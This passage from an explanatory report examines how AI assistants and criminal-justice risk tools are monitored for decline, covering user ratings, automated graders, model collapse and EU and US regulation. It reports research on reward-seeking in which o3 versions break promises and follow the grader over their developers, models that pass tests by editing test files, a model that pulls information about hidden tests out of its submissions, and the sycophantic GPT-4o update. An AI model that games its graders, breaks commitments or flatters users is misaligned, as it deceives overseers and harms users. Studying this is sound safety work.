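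Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They found evidence that behaviour had changed but none that capability had declined. This is a convincing criticism of the prime-number result, but changes in behaviour can matter just as much to users. In another part of the prime-number study, the researchers asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else. The June version added formatting marks, which would have broken any software that ran its output directly. Once the researchers removed the marks, about 70 per cent of the June programs were correct, compared with 50 per cent in March.

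Fixed tests also become less informative with age. Their questions can end up in training data, so a model scores well because it has learned the answers, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. A provider can add new questions, but it must keep some old ones to compare results from year to year.

### Finding new uses in the logs

To learn what people now use an assistant for, a provider has to look at its usage logs, which contain private conversations. Anthropic's Clio is a system for studying them without having staff read them. It works roughly as follows:

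1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, and the system removes groups that are too small to protect people's privacy.
4. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, and can follow how these change over time.

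Such a system can detect new tasks that nobody thought to test. If questions about a new tax law rise from almost nothing to 2 per cent of use, analysts can write test questions about that law and check the answers. The method is equivalent to tallying the answers on bail forms, except that the categories come from the data rather than a fixed list. OpenAI has since supported a similar analysis of ChatGPT use.

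Clio cannot show whether the answers were right. According to Rao and colleagues, its developers acknowledge that it also cannot determine for certain what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems. To protect privacy, Clio removes groups below a minimum size, so it may miss a rare but dangerous use. Lowering that minimum could expose individuals.

To find the idle-session bug in Claude Code, analysts would have needed technical records, such as the software version and the time since the last message. Grouping conversations by task would not have been enough alone, because the people affected were doing ordinary programming. OpenAI's Codex team used similar technical records to test whether users were more likely to stop using the tool on certain hardware or software versions.

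### Letting a model grade the answers

People can't read millions of answers, so providers have language models grade them. A grader might check whether an answer followed the user's instructions or contradicted a document. This method gives results within minutes and works on real conversations, including new kinds of task. But the grader makes mistakes, which can look like changes in the assistant.

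Suppose a grader flags 90 per cent of bad answers and, by mistake, 10 per cent of good ones. If 5 per cent of answers are bad, it flags 14 per cent of all answers. If the share of bad answers doubles to 10 per cent, the flagged share rises to only 18 per cent, so an analyst who treated the flagged share as the share of bad answers would greatly underestimate the decline in quality.

Now suppose the assistant is unchanged, but the provider replaces the grader with a stricter model that flags 14 per cent of good answers. The flagged share again rises to about 18 per cent. The analyst cannot tell from this figure alone whether the assistant got worse or the grader got stricter, just as a court cannot tell from arrest rates alone whether people committed more crimes or police caught more of them.

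Unlike a court, the provider can repeat the measurement by giving the new grader a stored set of old answers and seeing whether the flagged share changes. It can also have people check a random sample of recent answers and use the results to correct the grader's estimate, as hospitals can with a small sample of known diagnoses. Human checking works well for code or arithmetic but is less reliable for a long legal memo, on which two experts may disagree. Human checkers also cannot catch an error they share with the model.

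### Complaints and incident reports

Unlike tests, user reports come from the conditions in which people use the system, and they can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, as they did with Claude Code. But most people who get a bad answer never report it, and many who get a wrong answer do not know it. Participants in NIST's workshops also warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

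Reports can also contradict each other. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one person complained that the model took 20 minutes to do work that normally took two. Another found it faster than ever and saw no degradation. Both could have been right, since they may have had different tasks, settings or servers.

Reports are more useful when engineers can connect them to technical records. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that it could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. With enough reports, engineers can compare complaint rates across servers or software versions, which is more informative than the total number.

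Incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are each associated with one. These databases can show that a type of harm has occurred and warn other companies about it. They are a poor measure of whether a system is getting worse, because nobody knows how many uses went without incident. If reports double while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, but the database shows only the doubling. Rao and colleagues add that each database has its own criteria, that much of the reporting depends on news coverage, and that a harm spread across thousands of people may be too small to notice in any one case.

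### Gradual release and rollback

A provider can learn more about the effects of an update by releasing it gradually. A small random group of users gets the new version first while the rest keep the old one, and the provider compares the groups before extending the release. The users who keep the old version serve the same purpose as a hold-out group in a hospital. Because both groups bring similar tasks and read the same news, a difference between them probably comes from the update.

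Suppose users report a problem in 2 per cent of sessions with the old version and 2.4 per cent with the new one. With 20,000 sessions in each group, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison works even if most unhappy users stay silent, as long as they are equally likely to do so in both groups. A company that compared this month's total complaints with last month's could not separate the effect of the update from everything else that had changed.

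After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual releases, longer trial periods and broader tests for any change that might reduce intelligence. It also promised to test every system prompt change on each model and to have more staff use the public version. These measures address the reasons it gave for missing the faults. If engineers had looked only at averages, gradual release would have helped least with the idle-session bug, because most sessions in the new group would have been normal.

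Gradual release cannot detect a change in the world, such as a new tax law, because both groups use a model trained on the old law. It is also unlikely to catch a harm that develops over months, such as users losing the habit of checking answers, unless the provider keeps the groups separate for that long.

If an update turns out to be harmful, the provider can often roll the model back to the earlier version. Anthropic withdrew the length limit four days after introducing it, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A rollback cannot repair bad code that customers have already installed. Rollback is also much harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have, and it receives no logs from them. Rolling back also doesn't help when a model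 is out of date, since an earlier model will usually have even less information about recent events.

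## Do AI systems distort the data used to judge them?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering ChatGPT update that real users had liked in an earlier trial. Such a trial shows which version people prefer, but not whether their preference is a good measure of quality, just as arrest records do not show how much crime the police miss. It is similarly unclear whether an automated grader's scores measure quality when developers use the grader both to train a model and to test it. Models also write a growing share of the text used to train later models, much as police patrols produce the records used to plan later patrols.

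### What the thumbs-up measured

Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the system used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

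Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on its standard question sets, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups. The model's results on the question sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response.

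OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

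OpenAI's A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also served as a reward in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn more of them, so a good result was weak evidence of quality. A court makes the same mistake when it tests a risk score built on arrests against new arrests. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage, but these too mostly reflect what people like in the short term. The company did not measure how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the other changes. User feedback also helped it find the fault within days, so ratings have some value.

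Conversations with Anthropic's Claude provide better evidence about what ratings miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Examples include confirming a user's theory of persecution and scripting messages to a romantic partner. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

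The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words, which they often regretted, and above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Providers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but relying on them may reward harm that goes unnoticed. The comparison is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

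Developers can reduce the problem by combining ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, the model chose the best of up to 32 candidates. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it, so it did not reduce the problem, though raw thumbs ratings might have made it much worse.

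### Who rates, and who leaves

Most users never rate an answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) notes that those who do are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and that a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the system's true quality.

An invented example shows how a gap that large can arise. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good. One per cent of the users who get a good answer press thumbs-up, and 8 per cent of those who get a bad one press thumbs-down. The provider receives 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, so approval is 33 per cent although 80 per cent of the answers are good. If a new screen design then doubles the share of satisfied users who respond, approval rises to 50 per cent without any change in the answers.

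The timing of ratings also matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots designed to be engaging, found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. The developers used such predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, not directly as a reward.

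These gaps resemble the selective labels problem in bail, where the judge's decision hides the outcome, except that here users hide it themselves by staying silent or leaving. Losing users can make a product look better. Suppose 600 users like flattering answers and approve of 80 per cent of them, while 400 dislike flattery and approve of 40 per cent. Overall approval is 64 per cent. If half of those who dislike flattery leave, approval among the remaining 800 users rises to 70 per cent, although the product has not improved for anyone.

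A provider can at least count the people who leave. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examined whether people's ratings of Meta's assistant on their first day using it were related to whether they were still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. First-day ratings therefore predict only weakly who will leave. People may also stay with an assistant because it flatters them.

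Changes in who gives feedback can look like changes in the system. In over 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common, but they could not tell why. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The models may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so users sent fewer complaints about mistakes, and other kinds of conversation became a larger share of the feedback.

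Morandi and Viswanathan propose a statistical correction that estimates, for each topic, how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to respond. In one set of 50 trials, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true quality every time. But they simulated the feedback, so they knew what kind of bias to correct. A provider would have to check its assumptions about users who don't respond against some other source.

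Written comments are more useful than a bare thumbs-down because they can explain what went wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how well two models could improve 1,000 answers that users had criticised in real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem in 70 per cent of cases without the user's comment and 89 per cent with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent. These figures are approximate because a language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check.

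### Learning to please the grader

Automated graders respond to every answer, so they avoid the problem of users who give no feedback. But training rewards whatever the grader approves, which may not be good work. For example, if a grader runs tests on the model's code and the model can pass by editing the tests, training will reward that as much as writing a correct program. The model may learn only that trick, or it may learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will approve and producing it.

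Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure this general strategy, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that aims for the grader's approval and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict:

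1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train the first on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones.
3. Train the second on similar documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference, and subtract the second copy's rate of double quotation marks from the first's.

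A positive difference means the model follows the grader more than it follows the users. The documents have to cover both, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing. The researchers repeated the procedure with other coding habits, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users.

The test covered four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with each of the other parties. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

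In a further test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
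|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Before it was trained on any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time, so the big change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on what the grader rewarded rather than on what the developers wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

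This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run of one family of models. The versions had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main task sets. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets.

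Results from other models provide some support. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks, which they learned to pass by changing the test files. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points after training, compared with 2 in the original. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

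Reward-seeking can mislead anyone who uses a grader to monitor a released model. The invented grader from the previous section flags 90 per cent of bad answers and 10 per cent of good ones. At first, 10 per cent of the model's answers are bad, and the grader catches nine-tenths of them. Training against this grader cuts the bad answers it catches from 9 per cent of all answers to 1 per cent, but raises those it misses from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The grader now flags 10.6 per cent of all answers, including the good ones it flags by mistake. An analyst who still assumes that it catches 90 per cent of bad answers will estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of answers are bad, when the true figure is 4 per cent. That assumption was accurate before training, but the grader now catches only a quarter of the bad answers.

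Adding another grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and had models try to fix them with and without a user's comment. They then looked at cases where only the version written with the comment fixed the error. A strong model compared the two versions and could choose either or call a tie. It chose the corrected one 81 per cent of the time when a small model had written both, but only 55 per cent of the time when a larger model had. In a related test, a model was worse at judging corrections of errors that it could not fix without help. Similar models may therefore overlook the same faults, and developers need some checks that do not depend on a model's judgment, such as hidden software tests or answers checked by experts.

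### When models learn from models

A grader's odd preferences can also spread into the data for later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate about 78 times that of other responses. The reward used to train that personality had tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words.

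The habit then appeared without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found that it had spread during reinforcement learning, and that the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a later model, contained many goblins and gremlins. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from reusing model-written examples. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a slight tendency to agree with users could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

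A model trained on another model's output first loses rare cases. If this reuse continues for enough generations, the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this result *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Chance alone can make facts disappear when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that a given set omits the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Once that happens, neither the next model nor its successors can learn the fact. Common facts last longer, but with a limited sample and no fresh data they eventually disappear too.

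Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. Later generations predicted real articles less well and sometimes generated text that the original model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

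Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that the most alarming results come from experiments that throw away all earlier data at every step. Developers are more likely to add synthetic text to the real text they already have. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, from samples of equal size and with equal random variation. If each generation's data replace the last, every new sample adds an error of the same size, and by the hundredth model the typical error is 10 times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the new sample is only 1/*k* of the total at generation *k*. The variance of the estimate is then the first model's variance multiplied by

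1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*k*²

This sum never exceeds 1.65, so adding data limits the typical error to 1.28 times that of the first model, but does not stop the error from growing.

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any loss of accuracy to a loss that grows without limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and also that accumulating real data can mitigate it. Both can be true if "collapse" means a small loss in the first claim and an unlimited one in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare cases seriously, because it can harm minority groups while average accuracy looks fine. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) makes a similar argument about languages with little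 written material, where generated text can more easily swamp real text.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24 per cent of pages in a large public web archive contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and at that rate it would pass half in late 2029. Such text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected ones. This is much closer to AI text accumulating alongside human text than replacing it. But the figures cover pages of all ages, so the share among new pages may well be higher.

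Some synthetic text is better for training than the real text it replaces. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on text that other models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. On multiple-choice tests, they scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than models of the same size trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents. They did worse than some other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from such a narrow source. The experiment covered only one generation of training and used text based on articles that people wrote, so it does not show that models could keep training on synthetic text without human writing.

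The evidence so far suggests that developers who keep their human-written data can avoid a general collapse. But a developer who relied on pages from before 2022 to avoid AI-generated text would protect rare facts while leaving the model without information about later events. Like residents' crime reports in predictive policing, new human-written text is useful because it enters the data without passing through the model.

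### How close is the likeness to arrest data?

For user ratings, the likeness is exact in one respect. If we ignore complaints about good answers, the chance of a thumbs-down for a request *x* is

P(thumbs-down|x) = P(bad answer|x) × P(thumbs-down|bad answer, x)

This is the same as the equation for arrests, with bad answers in place of offences and users in place of the police. Here too, collecting more ratings does not separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of users' behaviour.

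The comparison with bail scores is weaker for graders. A bail score only predicts arrests, but an assistant produces the answers that are graded, so training can steer it towards answers that the grader wrongly rates highly. An arrest can also directly harm the person arrested, who may lose a job over it and get a higher score next time, whereas a rating does harm only later, if developers train on it and so change the answers that other people get.

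AI developers also have a remedy that courts lack. No one can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, but an answer that nobody rated can still be checked. With permission to read the conversations, a developer can pay experts to check a random sample. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of that figure, however few users rate answers.

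The experts have to judge whether answers are correct, not just which ones they like. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare answers from different models. The site is independent of the developers, but its users may still favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis. Experts also can't see some outcomes in a transcript, such as whether a user later regretted sending a message the assistant wrote. To measure those outcomes, a developer would have to follow people over time, as researchers do with parolees.

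## Do present rules prevent the same lapse?

An agency can have the data and methods to check its tool and still not do it. New York's bail agency and the Dutch probation service faced no penalty for leaving their tools unchecked. To prevent this, a rule has to specify who must check, what triggers a check, which data the checker must use, who sees the result, and what happens if nobody does the check. Omitting one of these can make the rule ineffective. An agency with a duty but no deadline can put off the check every year, and an agency that doesn't have to show anyone the result can find an error and do nothing.

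### Europe's duty to monitor

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest monitoring duty. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines as AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes law enforcement authorities' use of AI to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, makes a system's provider responsible for monitoring it. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. It must write a monitoring plan, "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy.

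This makes the provider responsible, but the definition of a provider fits a company with a finished product better than it fits OxRec, which one group designed and another put into software. The Dutch probation service is probably the provider, though it could dispute that.

The article sets no interval between checks and no error threshold that would require one. It also lets the provider choose which data to use, from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or other sources, and the data need not include outcomes. Law enforcement users may withhold data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. That would seldom cover old convictions but might cover open investigations, so an outside developer could get an incomplete record of who reoffended.

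If the Act had applied to OxRec from 2018, a seemingly adequate plan to compare the total numbers of predicted and actual reoffenders each year could still have failed to reveal the swapped formulas. The Act's other requirements, on documentation and robustness, might have led to their discovery sooner.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which supervisors can demand. Article 72 does not require the provider to publish the monitoring results, so a judge who reads a risk score in a probation report may never learn how well that score has performed.

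The Act is much stronger on penalties. Member states must set penalties for any infringement. The EU's own AI Office supervises some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them, and it can fine these providers for breaking any applicable provision. National supervisors remain responsible for tools that law enforcement authorities provide, and each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. A probation service may therefore face a weaker penalty than a software company would for the same neglect.

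### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including risk assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cobalt, the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

It also changed one of Article 72's four paragraphs. The original text required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of what each plan must include, by 2 February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 instead. Providers must still monitor their systems, but the Commission can no longer use the template to require, for example, that every plan compare predicted with actual rates. The European Parliament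 and Council of the EU argue that providers will be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

The start date of the monitoring duty is not entirely clear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but the duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, therefore follows the Act's wording and lists monitoring as applicable to high-risk products since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the article that classifies systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty has little practical effect until they apply.

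The gap is larger for older systems. The Act will apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is lawfully in service by then, later copies of the same model are also exempt. Public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but a private company could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely.

The exemption spares providers from redesigning products that they built before the requirements existed. But it is poorly suited to drift, because an instrument unchanged for fifteen years is especially likely to be out of date, and its owner can avoid the monitoring duty by leaving it unchanged. Shifting the intercept may be too small a change to end the exemption, but a full rebuild probably would end it, so an owner who suspects that a tool needs rebuilding has a reason not to check.

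### Is OxRec an AI system at all?

These duties apply to OxRec only if it is legally an "AI system", which Dutch authorities have not settled. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. OxRec is a formula with thirteen inputs. Its developers calculated the weights with Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating patients' chances of survival.

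The probation service told inspectors that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectors' report, rejects this argument because the definition of AI does not require adaptation. The inspectors also concluded that OxRec infers, since its developers trained it on data about Swedish prisoners that included their later offences, as developers do with many machine-learning models. They classed it as a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the requirements by 2 August 2030, twelve years after the service adopted it.

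Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find this reasoning plausible but less certain than the inspectors suggest. They agree about adaptation, because most machine-learning systems also stay fixed once in use. They consider two objections to the claim that OxRec infers.

One objection to calling OxRec an AI system is that the Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec does not seem to fit this exclusion, because it combines many factors in a way that no rule of thumb could reproduce. The other objection is that people chose OxRec's factors and the form of its equation, and the computer only estimated the weights. A neural network can learn that young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group without anyone specifying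 that group in advance. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning.

Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that simple machine learning does not differ in principle from statistics. The two are usually distinguished by purpose, with statistics used to explain and machine learning to predict, and OxRec is used to predict. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice, which will ultimately decide the matter, could read "infers" more strictly and exclude both OxRec and simple machine learning.

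The inspectors also decided that Static-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which the probation service uses to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, are not AI systems because people devised their scoring rules. That decision is harder to defend, because the points those rules assign also come from statistical research, and Bijlsma and colleagues think the exclusion for human-made rules was probably meant for software that sorts or filters a database. Some instruments could still fall outside the definition of an AI system because staff can fill them in on paper, without a machine.

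These distinctions don't matter for monitoring, because a score becomes outdated when the world changes, whether a computer or a committee chose the weights. The inspectors' reading would also exempt the instruments with the weaker record of testing. Developers tested OxRec on Dutch data before its adoption, but the service also used STABLE-2007 (about 1,100 times a year) and ACUTE-2007 (about 400), which have no known Dutch test.

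If the Act counts every fitted formula as AI, it could also reach scores that predict which students will drop out or who will develop heart disease, although only some of these uses would be high-risk. If it counts few formulas, it will fail to cover scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though it expressly lists that use. Bijlsma and colleagues do not resolve this dilemma because they cannot foresee the effects in other fields. A monitoring rule could avoid it by applying to any score that officials use in decisions about liberty, whatever method produced it.

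The classification also matters because the Act bans systems that predict a person's offending solely from profiling. The inspectors thought OxRec fell outside the ban because staff make the final assessment, but they doubted how independent that assessment was. In interviews with five probation workers, they heard that OxRec counted as much as the worker's own estimate and sometimes decided doubtful cases. If human review became a formality, the tool could move from the regulated category to the banned one.

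The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has not accepted the inspectors' classification. In a letter to Parliament, it promised that the probation service will follow the AI Act "if applicable" and will investigate which of its algorithms the Act covers.

### Federal agencies and medical devices

In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to monitor their high-impact uses of AI. A use is high-impact when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies were to conduct periodic human reviews and look for changes in the system or the conditions of its use. The memorandum did not specify how often to conduct the reviews or require agencies to compare AI outputs with actual outcomes.

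The memorandum's sanction was unusually direct, since an agency that could not meet the minimum practices had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. That would have put pressure on a body like the Dutch probation service, which kept using OxRec for seven months after the inspectors' warning. But the memorandum did not cover state courts, which make most American bail decisions. A later memorandum could also easily replace it, just as it had replaced one that was only a year old.

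The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used change-control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer describes in advance how it may modify its software, how it will test each modification and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This removes one reason to leave an outdated model alone, whereas the EU's exemption for unchanged systems strengthens that reason. But a plan is optional, and it does not necessarily require anyone to look for the drift that would justify a change.

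In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request creates no duty, but it suggests that the agency had not yet settled on a method, even for devices whose predictions doctors can often check within days.

### Laws for the largest AI developers

Three American states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws, which the trade publication The Paypers summarises in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and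 72 hours in New York. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Reportable incidents in California include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 would not have had to be reported. Based on what OpenAI reported, the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users would not have either. A developer could comply with these laws while its assistant's answers to tax questions became steadily less accurate.

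California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Neither duty requires them to measure how often their models' answers to users turn out to be right.

Illinois goes further on independence by requiring large developers to have a yearly audit by an outside body from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Dutch probation service had neither a fixed date for review nor an outside reviewer. How well the audits detect drift will depend on what auditors are asked to check. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its framework will learn little about whether the model still works, unless the framework commits the developer to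 measuring that.

The First Step Act of 2018, a narrower American law, comes closest to imposing a duty to revalidate. Each year, the Justice Department must review PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool, validate it statistically and publish the results. This requirement led to the National Institute of Justice's revalidations discussed earlier.

| Rule | Who must check | What starts a check | Against what data | Who sees the result | If nobody does it |
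|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Provider's own plan | Performance data; outcomes not required | Supervisors, on request | National penalties or AI Office fines |
| Memorandum M-25-21, as issued | Federal agency | Periodic review, no set interval | Not specified | Mainly the agency | Agency must stop the use or get a waiver |
| FDA change-control plan | Manufacturer | A planned change | Tests set out in the plan | FDA | Manufacturer cannot rely on the plan for that change |
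| California and New York laws | Large developer | Framework's schedule or a serious incident | Developer's risk assessments | State; public sees the framework | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor, from 2028 | Every year | Depends on the audit's scope | Depends on the audit's scope | State enforcement |
| First Step Act | Justice Department | Every year | Reoffending records | Public | No set fine |

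The First Step Act is the only one of these rules that requires revalidation at a fixed interval, using recorded outcomes, with published results. The revalidations have gone ahead even though the Act sets no fine, so a public deadline may partly substitute for a penalty. But a duty to measure an error does not ensure that anyone removes it, since the reviews have found the same racial differences in overprediction in successive versions of PATTERN.

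### The case against heavier duties

Cost was one of the EU's main reasons for delay. The European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that technical standards and national supervisors arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that has to guess which tests a supervisor will accept may have to pay for a second set. The burden is greatest for small companies, because writing a plan costs about as much for a tool with 500 users as for one with 500,000.

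This is a good reason to delay elaborate requirements, but not basic ones. An agency can test its software on one invented case and tabulate outcomes once a year without a standard, and requiring both would cost little.

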